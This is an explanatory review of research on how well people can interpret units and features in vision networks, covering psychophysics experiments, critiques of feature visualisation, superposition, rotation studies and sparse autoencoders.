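In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested recognition but not naming. In the main version of their experiment, participants saw nine images that strongly excited a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that had the opposite effect. They had to pick which of two new photographs also excited the channel strongly. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct.

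With feature visualisations as examples, the ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time. With top natural images, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without examples, they were close to chance. If participants either knew the answer or guessed with a half chance of being right, they knew it in 64 per cent of trials with feature visualisations and 84 per cent with natural images.

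A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results, and people who had worked with such networks did no better than others. When participants saw only one strongly activating example, accuracy fell to 65 per cent with a synthetic picture and 73 per cent with a photograph. Many publications show readers only one synthetic picture per unit.

Borowski and colleagues also compared channels chosen for their clear pictures with channels picked at random. Participants did slightly better on the chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. This is some evidence that the published examples are not far from typical, though such a small experiment could easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by taking the new photographs from the extremes of each channel's range.

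Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) recount in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that a 2021 experiment by an overlapping team again found synthetic pictures helpful but no better than photographs. Their own study extended the task to nine networks. They picked about 84 units at random from each, 767 in all, and recruited more than 1,900 people online. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

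With photographs as examples, participants answered correctly in roughly 80 per cent of trials for every network. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs scored slightly worse. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs for every network the researchers tested them on. The researchers did not test synthetic pictures for vision transformers because they had no method they trusted for making them.

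Those scores describe the easiest version of the task. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated it for two networks with less extreme photographs. In the first step, they took the more strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than 99 per cent of ImageNet images did. Accuracy with photographic examples dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder one.

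The researchers considered whether photographs that moderately activate a unit might do so for a different reason than those that activate it most, which would make the harder task unfair. They thought this unlikely because the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. But a smooth distribution doesn't show that the content stays the same. The DINOv3 feature that responds strongly to tennis balls responds moderately to green surfaces. A description based on the top images often fails to predict a unit's ordinary behaviour, whether because the harder task was unfair or because people had grasped only part of the pattern.

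### What people can guess from the wrong examples

The two-photograph task also has a design flaw, which *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) exposed with a control experiment. Participants see examples of what a unit does not respond to, and they can use these to rule out one of the answers. If those examples all show corn, the photograph of corn is probably wrong, and the participant can choose the other one without knowing what the unit detects.

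Colin and colleagues took trials from the 2023 study for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weak examples but replaced the strong ones with images from the exact middle of the unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so people who relied on understanding it should have scored 50 per cent. Participants scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 people) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 people).

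In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 gains 23 points and ViT-B/32 about 27, which reverses the ranking. But this reversal depends on simply subtracting the baseline from each score. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, and ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. Each network achieved between 0.57 and 0.58 of its possible gain. It is safer to conclude that the original scores do not establish which network is easier to understand.

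The same doubt applies to an automated version of the task, which researchers wanted because testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt. A program took the participant's place and used a standard measure of visual similarity to choose whichever photograph looked more like the strong examples. Its choices matched people's moderately well for early layers of ResNet-50 and less well for later ones. Agreement in the early layers reached 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

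Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a score that needs no human responses and correlates well with the earlier human results. According to the project's website (Brendel Group, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*), the score also reproduces the human ranking of the networks. Colin and colleagues summarise the paper's main finding as a long tail, in which a minority of units that are very hard to interpret account for most of the differences between networks. An average of 80 per cent can therefore include both units that people understand almost perfectly and units they cannot understand.

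The score is still in use. *Complete or Sparse* (October 2026) applies it to four vision networks and to 168 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The score makes large comparisons practical, but its agreement with the human ranking is weaker evidence that it works now that the control experiment has undermined that ranking.

### Pointing and describing

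Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that people cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They tested six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

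The researchers tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, so that units with several unrelated meanings would not distort the comparison. They chose one photograph for each of 559 broad categories and took the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction. This gave 1,677 trials per network, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture made with MACO, nine natural images that strongly activated it, and heat maps showing where in those images the feature was active.

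In the pointing task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to appear. The score, from 0 to 100, depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in the heat map, with the map's average value set at 50. For example, if 70 per cent of the pixels lie below the average, a click on a pixel that exceeds 85 per cent of the others scores 75, because it ranks halfway between the average and the maximum.

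In the describing task, participants wrote one sentence about the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers measured plausibility by using CLIP to compare the sentence with crops from the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19, and the highest scores were about 0.35. The researchers measured agreement by using a language model to compare the sentences that different people wrote for the same feature. The model represents similar sentences by similar lists of numbers.

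About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks. The table gives Colin and colleagues' results, with each network's median score on the first three measures.

| Network | Training | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
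| DINOv2 | images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People did far better than chance on every network, so the typical feature made some sense to them. But all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may owe some of their performance to features that work well but make little sense to people. The low scores could also arise because the autoencoder failed to separate some features properly.

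The size of the gap is uncertain. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heat maps made by a second method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. The comparison at equal size also includes only one label-trained network. The result for descriptions looks firmer, since ViT-B still scored above the four foundation models when each of six other image-and-text models replaced CLIP.

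Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They felt surest about DINOv2, although it came last on pointing and agreement. They gave plausible descriptions of some features that they failed to locate. They also located some features that they described badly, so people can recognise a feature without being able to name it.

The researchers then looked for properties that correlated with high scores. One was locality, or how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the image. Its correlation was 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense because a small active region shows people where to look. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored well above DINOv2 on pointing.

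The other property was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. This agreement had correlations of 0.84 to 0.85 with the three measures on one set of human judgements, but on a second set the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, had no clear relationship with the scores.

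Colin and colleagues acknowledge that all these correlations rest on six data points, one per network, and that the two properties may vary together. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found no reliable relationship between how localised an individual unit's response was and how easily people could interpret it. They tested neurons with a different task, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a pattern across six networks may not hold across individual features.

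The small number of networks also weakens the claim in the paper's title that capability and interpretability are separate. None of the correlations between the human scores and performance on standard tasks was significant. But with only six networks, even the correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and success at dividing an image into labelled regions was not significant, so the study could have missed a real trade-off.

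### Replacing the participant with a language model

Other researchers have tried to automate naming. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) describes two earlier methods that don't need Broden's labelled pixels. MILAN (2022) searches for a phrase that fits the regions where a unit is active, and CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses an image-and-text model to compare the unit with any list of words the researcher supplies. The 2026 study itself adapts a test developed for language models.

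They divided each image into a grid of sixteen patches and had a captioning model describe every patch. A language model received the captions for five images that strongly activated a feature, along with the activation in each patch, and proposed what the feature detects. It then used this proposal to predict the activations in ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

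Chiaburu and colleagues applied the test to 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image collection, with about 200 features in each. The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across combinations. When they shuffled the captions in one setting, the average fell to −0.01, so the better scores reflect a real connection between the words and the activations.

They also report the share of features with a statistically significant correlation, which ran from 36 to 81 per cent. Significance is too low a standard for counting a feature as nameable. Ten images supply 160 patches, and with that many, a correlation of about 0.16 is significant even though it accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation. Some of the significant correlations must also have been negative, because in one setting 56.7 per cent of the features reached significance while the median correlation was only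 0.05.

The score depends on the language model as well as on the feature. With the same autoencoder, vision network and images, the average rose from 0.20 with a small version of Google's Gemma to 0.35 with a larger one. The score also depends on the captions. A caption such as "a close-up of a bird's feathers" omits most of the visual detail, and a feature that responds to the omitted detail will look uninterpretable. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a low score is due to the feature. The problem is especially serious for patterns without a familiar name, because the test uses only the information in the captions.

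A comparison with human scores offers limited support for the method. Sixteen participants did the same task as the language model for two features, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the model's at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Both features were easy to name, so the comparison doesn't show how the method performs on features that are hard to name.

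Automatic measures also give conflicting results. In the last layer of DINOv2, autoencoder features scored higher than the network's original units on the language-model test (0.35 against 0.28), but lower on a measure of how similar a feature's preferred images are to one another (0.050 against 0.060). Depending on the measure, a researcher could conclude that the autoencoder had made the network easier to interpret or that it had not.

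### Why no single percentage exists

Most units are within human understanding, since people described almost two thirds of AlexNet's units and chose the right photograph well above chance in every network tested. But features without a usable description are also common. People had no valid description for 24 per cent of the units in AlexNet's most readable layer and 51 per cent in its second layer, and more accurate networks still have such features.

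A more exact figure would depend on how researchers decide what counts as nameable. In AlexNet's first layer, 59 per cent of units can be named if people write the descriptions, but only about 22 per cent if the words have to come from the Broden dataset. The share also falls when a name has to cover a wider range of activations, because a name that fits a unit's top nine photographs may not fit those at the 99th percentile.

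Researchers who use sparse autoencoders choose how many features there are to count. Colin and colleagues trained theirs to produce ten features for every number in the network's representation of a patch, and Chiaburu and colleagues used 16 or 32. Colin's group then tested the features that mattered most for a prediction, while Chiaburu's group tested those with the highest average activation. The autoencoders in Colin's study reproduced only 71 to 90 per cent of the variation in the networks' activations, and nobody has rated what was in the remainder.

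None of these tests shows why a unit fails. They count both a polysemantic unit and a unit that responds to one unfamiliar pattern as failures.

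## The view that the pictures mislead

A picture can be unreadable even when there is no doubt about what the unit detects. The clearest cases are the units in a classifier's output layer, because training ties each of them to a labelled class such as candle or zebra. Görgün and colleagues used different methods to make pictures for the same class units in ResNet-50, then used CLIP, a separate network, to identify them. CLIP chose the right class for 66.6 per cent of the pictures made with VITAL, close to its 69.1 per cent for real photographs. It was right for 12.9 per cent of the pictures made with MACO and 6.7 per cent of those made with the older Fourier method.

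People also found the VITAL pictures easier to read. In the hardest part of a 58-person study, participants saw a picture without its class name and described it in a word or short phrase. Their descriptions were much closer to the true class name for VITAL's pictures than for the other methods' pictures. VITAL copies activation patterns from photographs of the class, so some of the clarity comes from those photographs. But the comparison shows that a unit with a good name can have a picture that few people recognise.

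### Pictures and photographs inside the network

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether InceptionV1 processes pictures made by activation maximisation the same way as photographs. A photograph of a cat excites units for fur, ears and paws before it excites the output unit for cats. A picture that explains how the network recognises cats should excite many of the same units. If it excites the cat unit through other units instead, it doesn't show how the network recognises cats in photographs.

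The researchers picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten pictures for each class unit. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for pairs of images, using Spearman correlation. This is 1 if two images rank a layer's activations in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They then rescaled the results:

score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

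Here s_picture is the average correlation between a class's pictures and its photographs, s_same is the average for two photographs of the same class, and s_different is the average for photographs of different classes. A picture scores 1 if the network processes it like another photograph of the class, and a picture of an aeroplane scores 0 if it is no closer to photographs of aeroplanes than photographs of pizza are.

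The score stayed near 0 for about the first two thirds of the network and then rose. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some rise near the end is unavoidable because the search raises the activation of the final unit, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in late layers can still come from different processing. In ResNet-50, even the late layers didn't match. Görgün and colleagues mapped the activations just before the output for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five clusters, while the Fourier pictures of all five breeds fell on a single point far from any of them.

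An anonymous reviewer asked whether the pictures failed simply because they were unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the baseline measurements with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more alike than the pictures and photographs had been. An ordinary change of dataset can't explain the result, though the pictures may differ from the training data far more than either collection does.

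The check's weakness is that it compares all the activations in a layer, including those that don't affect the class unit. A picture of only beaks, repeated across a blank background, would excite the beak units but match photographs of whole birds poorly. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level details may differ, but they expect agreement in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects, and much of the mismatch was in those middle layers. Still, a low score doesn't show that the picture excites none of the right units. A picture can also pass the check and suggest the wrong name, for example if a unit detects grass and its picture shows a realistic cow on grass.

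Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its feature visualisations while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged.

A reply to their study, *Feature Accentuation* (2024), repeated the check with a different kind of picture. The search starts from a photograph and maximises

a(x) − λ · ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the photograph, f gives the activations in an early layer, and the second term penalises the image for moving away from the photograph's activations. Conventional feature visualisations failed the check again. The new pictures passed, and on average their activations were closer to those of the class's photographs than the photographs' activations were to one another. With λ set to zero, the pictures drifted back towards ordinary feature visualisations. The penalty partly builds in this success, since it directly rewards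 natural activations, but the experiment shows that activation maximisation doesn't have to take an unnatural route.

Activation maximisation can also mislead when it starts from a photograph. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised the school bus class unit, the result looked like a school bus, although the original photograph had inhibited that unit. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore recommend masking the parts of the picture that did not contribute to the unit's response to the original photograph.

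### What a peak reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues proved that even if the search finds the image with the highest activation, this guarantees very little about how the unit responds to other images.

For x between 0 and 1, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰ both have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1. But at x = 0.8, f is 0.8 and g is about 0.11. Someone who knew only the two extremes could not tell whether the value at 0.8 was near the top or the bottom of the range.

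The general proof uses the same idea, with the lowest and highest activations scaled to 0 and 1:

1. Without knowing anything else, a person can guess 0.5 for every image and never be wrong by more than 0.5.
2. Draw a line between the image with the lowest activation and the image with the highest. One possible unit stays at 0 until the midpoint of this line and then climbs to 1. Another climbs to 1 by the midpoint and stays there.
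3. Both units have the same extremes, so a person who knows only the extremes has to make the same guess for both.
4. At the midpoint, the true activations are 0 and 1. Any single guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units, so knowing the extremes guarantees nothing better than the uninformed guess in step 1.

A neural network can compute both f and g, so knowing that the unit belongs to a network doesn't help to tell them apart. Knowing that the network was trained to minimise its error, or that the function consists of straight pieces, doesn't help either. Knowing that the function never falls as x rises isn't enough, since that is true of both. For convex functions, which never bend downwards, the guaranteed error is smaller, but it can still be a quarter of the range. A known limit on how steeply the function can change helps only if the limit is low enough, and even then it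 only helps to tell whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

The two classes of function that pass every version of the test are constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input. A straight-line function fails with as few as two inputs, and an image has far more. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

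Geirhos and colleagues note that activation maximisation could reveal a linear function if the search were suitably constrained. For the unit 3x₁ + 4x₂, with the length of its input limited to 1, multiplying the best input by the highest activation recovers the weights. Units deep in a network are not linear, but some may be closer to linear than others. For 84 units of InceptionV1, the researchers compared people's scores on the two-photograph task with how much the gradient changed direction during a search. Units whose gradient changed direction less at the start were somewhat easier for people to understand (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure, based on the whole search, showed no relationship, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

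The theorem describes the worst case. For every unit, some other possible function has the same extremes but would make the prediction fail, though training may rarely produce that function. Participants in the two-photograph experiments did much better than chance with synthetic pictures, so the units they saw must have behaved roughly as the pictures suggested. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, since an observer's guesses can happen to suit particular units. They add that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They leave open how often training produces such units, which is what someone looking at a typical picture needs to know.

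The theorem also applies to photographs. Two units can have the same ten best photographs and respond differently to everything else, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, so the proof can't explain why people do worse with synthetic pictures than with photographs. The theorem concerns predicting activations, which is harder than naming a pattern. If x measures how closely an image resembles a wheel, f and g are both wheel detectors, but g is much stricter. A picture of the peak would suggest the right name for either.

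### Activations below the peak

Most of a unit's effect in practice comes from activations well below its peak. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and measured how this changed the network's accuracy and error on 50,000 photographs. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly each one activated the channel and calculated how much of the channel's total effect came from the highest-ranked photographs.

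| Photographs included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each of the top hundred photographs had nearly eight times the average effect, but there are so few of them that together they account for only 1.5 per cent of the total effect. A description of the peak therefore covers only a small part of the unit's influence. The totals count helpful and harmful effects alike, so many tiny shifts in the network's predictions add up. For this reason, the figures don't show that a unit has an equally important job at every level of activation.

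Showing only a unit's peak would be harmless if the unit responded to weaker examples of the same thing at lower activations. This is roughly true of some units. Unit 140 in the last group of layers responds to birds across most of its range, though to different kinds at different levels. But unit 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dogs and similar animals. Someone who saw only a picture of its peak would probably name it "snow" and not know about the dogs.

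This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a readable picture, but it explains few of the unreadable pictures. The peak of unit 136 is easy to name, though the name is incomplete because it ignores the lower range. With an unreadable picture, people can't name even the peak.

### Units that respond to something missing

An image that maximises a unit's activation also leaves out whatever lowers it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. To do this, a unit needs only a negative weight on the concept and some other source of activation. Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure how strongly two patterns are present, each from 0 to 1. A unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) is most active at (1, 0). A unit that computes only x₁ also reaches its maximum there. A picture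 of (1, 0) shows the first pattern without the second, so it doesn't reveal that adding the second would silence one of the units.

Hesse and colleagues trained a very small network to tell whether an image of scattered coloured dots included a green one. The output for "no green" received positive input from red and blue dots and negative input from green. The image patches that activated it most contained red and blue dots. These patches look like a random assortment and give no information about green, even though the unit has a short, exact description. The patches that activated it least contained the green dot.

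The researchers then looked for the same effect in networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a small patch into one corner. In VGG-19, a random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while one chosen from the patches that activated the unit least lowered it to 0.94. In ResNet-50, the average fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with random patches and to 0.03 with the chosen ones. The chosen patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in a vision transformer.

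These counts use a broad definition. Almost any unit with negative weights will respond less to something, and the researchers searched for the patches that produced the lowest response in each unit. For the convolutional networks, they also averaged over the whole map before negative values were set to zero, so part of the drop may come from the corner containing the patch rather than from a weaker response to the rest of the photograph. In the middle layers of ResNet-50, the extra drop was smaller.

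One ResNet-50 channel that helps to identify Border collies responds to features of that breed and is inhibited by features of the Leonberger, another long-haired dog. The inhibition seems to help the network tell the two breeds apart. An image that maximises the activation can show the collie's features, but not that the Leonberger's features inhibit the channel. Hesse and colleagues recommend also searching for the image that minimises the activation. *Feature Visualization* had already included such images in 2017, though without treating them as evidence of absent concepts.

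### What the defenders of the method accept

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who use activation maximisation themselves, warned in *Feature Visualization* that a genuine picture can still mislead by showing only one facet of what a unit represents. They said that photographs have a big advantage in variety, and that activation maximisation on its own would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues call the pictures useful for exploring a network and recommend combining them with photographs, but object to treating a picture as confirmation that a unit does what it appears to do.

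The pictures also sometimes agree with other evidence. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), researchers used labelled examples of six concepts (pool table, building, boat, car, cat and horse) to find directions in a network's activation space, then searched for images that matched each direction. The images showed exaggerated features related to the right concepts and were consistent with the photographs that best matched each direction. The researchers judged this by eye and knew the concepts in advance, so the result is weak evidence about units whose meaning nobody knows, but it does count against the idea that the search always produces something unrelated to what the network detects. Exaggeration can make a picture look odd, as in the face-like images that Bladon and Bent made, but the picture can still be a useful clue to what the unit responds to.

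### What remains when people see only photographs

If the search alone made units hard to read, replacing its pictures with photographs should make every unit readable. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants made a little less than half as many errors with photographs as with synthetic pictures. This difference gives only a rough estimate of how much of the difficulty comes from the pictures, because the two-photograph task has flaws.

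Many units are hard to interpret even from real photographs. The raters who examined AlexNet for Bau and colleagues saw only patches of such photographs, and they still had no valid description for more than a third of its units.

Photographs help even less with a unit's less typical responses. *Feature Accentuation* reports a test in which people saw a photograph that strongly activated a unit but, inside the network, was unlike the unit's top natural images. They then chose which of two similar photographs also activated the unit strongly. With no explanation they were right 50.3 per cent of the time, close to chance. Accuracy rose only to 55.9 per cent with the top natural images and 58.4 per cent with pictures made by the new method. The paper reports a significant advantage for its method, but the standard error of each average was about 5 points, twice the gap between the two kinds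 of explanation.

Describing the whole range of a unit's activations doesn't solve the problem either. Oikarinen and Weng described each unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its responses to thousands of photographs. For ResNet-50, the activations predicted from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, twice the figure for the best earlier method. But when the predictions replaced the real activations inside the network, they scored only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Better concepts or a better program for recognising them would probably raise these scores, but Oikarinen and Weng believe much of the difficulty arises because the units have no simple explanation.

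Misleading pictures are therefore a good explanation for unreadable class units, whose names are known, and probably for a large share of the hidden units that people recognise easily in photographs. They can't explain the third of AlexNet's units that people failed to describe from photographs. The top photographs may mislead too, since they are also extremes, but that mostly explains why a name is too narrow. When people can't name a unit from nine real photographs that activate it most strongly, the difficulty more likely comes from what the unit responds to.

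## The view that one unit mixes several nameable features

A unit can be impossible to name even when people recognise everything that activates it. On this view, most of a network's features have names, but a single unit responds to several of them. The standard example is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it detects something the two share, because its synthetic pictures contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. If the unit responded only to a shape that cats and cars have in common, whiskers would do little to raise its activation, and activation maximisation would probably not have produced them.

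Olah and colleagues also found mixing in the network's weights. Layer mixed4c has a unit that detects cars. The next layer has no such unit, and the car signal goes instead to several units that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs. Mixed4c had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be due to an inability to separate them. Olah and colleagues suggest that the mixing saves units and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The weights show that the mixing occurs, but not that saving units is the reason.

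A unit can have several preferred patterns without mixing several nameable features. Another unit of InceptionV1 responds to dogs' heads facing either way. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then combines them, and people have one name for the result.

Mixing can also explain some unreadable pictures. If fur raises a unit's activation and a headlamp raises it further, the image with the highest activation contains both, perhaps in the same place. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes a unit in a late layer for which the search produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever image it started from.

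### Five features in two units

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks small enough to analyse completely. One of their examples stores five features in two units. The five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart, and each feature produces these activations when it is present at full strength:

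| Feature | Angle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 2 responds to feature 2 at 0.95 and to feature 3 at 0.59, so an image with both gives it an activation of 1.54. If feature 2 is fur and feature 3 is a headlamp, the unit looks polysemantic, even though each feature has its own direction.

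The next layer can recover a feature by taking a weighted sum of the two activations, with the feature's direction as the weights. If only feature 1 is present, its reading is 1. The readings for features 2 and 5 are 0.31, because their directions overlap with that of feature 1, and the readings for features 3 and 4 are −0.81. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before applying ReLU also removes the errors for features 2 and 5, but it lowers the reading for feature 1 to 0.69. Making all the directions about 20 per cent longer, and increasing the subtraction to match, restores that reading to 1.

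The scheme can fail when two features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, each has a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, has a reading of 0.62, so the subtraction leaves only feature 2. But if each feature appears independently in 5 per cent of images, only about 2.3 per cent of images contain two or more of the five. If each appeared in half of all images, 81 per cent would contain two or more, which would make the scheme useless.

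Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress artificial features into fewer units than there were features, and then reconstruct them. The pentagon emerged from this training, without being designed, when the features were rare. When features were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At an intermediate frequency it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The final ReLU was essential, since a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has units.

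These experiments show that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but not that it explains the units of InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. They built the artificial data out of separate, rare features, and the hypothesis assumes that photographs are made of such features too. The two numbers in the pentagon can also be negative, but activations in InceptionV1 cannot, so feature 4 would disappear in that network.

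Layers without negative activations can still store more features than they have units. In a two-unit layer, three features could have the activations (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The next layer can detect the first by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, and the second by adding the two units and subtracting 1. This method fails if the first and third features appear together, because the network then detects the second.

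If this account is right, mixed units let the network use more features than it otherwise could, so they aren't mistakes in themselves. The drawback is an occasional false reading, which is most likely when a photograph combines things that seldom appeared together in the training photographs.

### Whether single units are special

If features are directions, researchers have no obvious reason to study single units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) argued that meaning lies in the whole space of activations, not in individual units. The researchers picked random directions in a layer and collected the images that gave the highest response along each. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for another shared a round stroke at the top. These groups looked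 as coherent as the groups for single units, and so did the groups of photographs from AlexNet. The researchers judged coherence by eye, from a handful of top images per direction.

The rotation experiment by Bau's group tested this claim with labelled images. If any direction is as good as a unit, replacing the units with random mixtures of them should change which concepts they match but not how many. In the extended version of the study, Zhou and colleagues report that fully rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced the number of distinct concepts that had a detector by 80 per cent, and that smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Retraining the layers above raised accuracy from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 per cent with the original units and to 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones, so the rotation barely affected the network's ability to learn the task.

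The same study suggests that Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference because the few images that most activate a direction can make it look more consistent than it is. For some concepts, such as heads, the image patches that most activated a random mixture looked highly consistent, but the mixture matched the concept less well across the whole collection.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out how ReLU makes units different from other directions. Reordering the units or multiplying them by positive numbers has the same effect before ReLU as after it, but rotating them does not. For example, if two units have the values 1 and −1, ReLU changes them to (1, 0), and a 45-degree rotation then gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

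They tested this on residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running total. The standard ResNet-50 applies ReLU to the total after each block, and rotating the total reduced the number of interpretable units, as in AlexNet. When they trained a ResNet-50 without this ReLU, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this ReLU, rotation increased the number. However, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than the standard ResNet-50, with or without rotation.

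Szegedy's claim therefore seems wrong for layers that end in ReLU and may be close to right for others. Vision transformers also keep a running total without applying a function like ReLU to it, and this may be why Yamauchi and colleagues got poor pictures from transformer neurons. But all three studies compared units only with random directions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, particular directions should be better than units or random directions, and finding them requires a search.

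### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The usual tool for this search is a sparse autoencoder. Chiaburu and colleagues trace the idea to work by Olshausen and Field in the 1990s, which represented natural images as combinations of a few elements from a set with more elements than the images had dimensions. A sparse autoencoder does the same with a layer's activations:

1. The researcher runs many photographs through the network and records the layer's activations at various positions. Each record is a list of numbers, x.
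2. For each of a large set of candidate features, the autoencoder computes a strength, fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ), where the weights eᵢ and the constant cᵢ start at random values.
3. It multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, dᵢ, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where b is a constant list.
4. It computes the loss, L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x). The first term measures the error of the reconstruction, and the second grows with the total strength of the features used.
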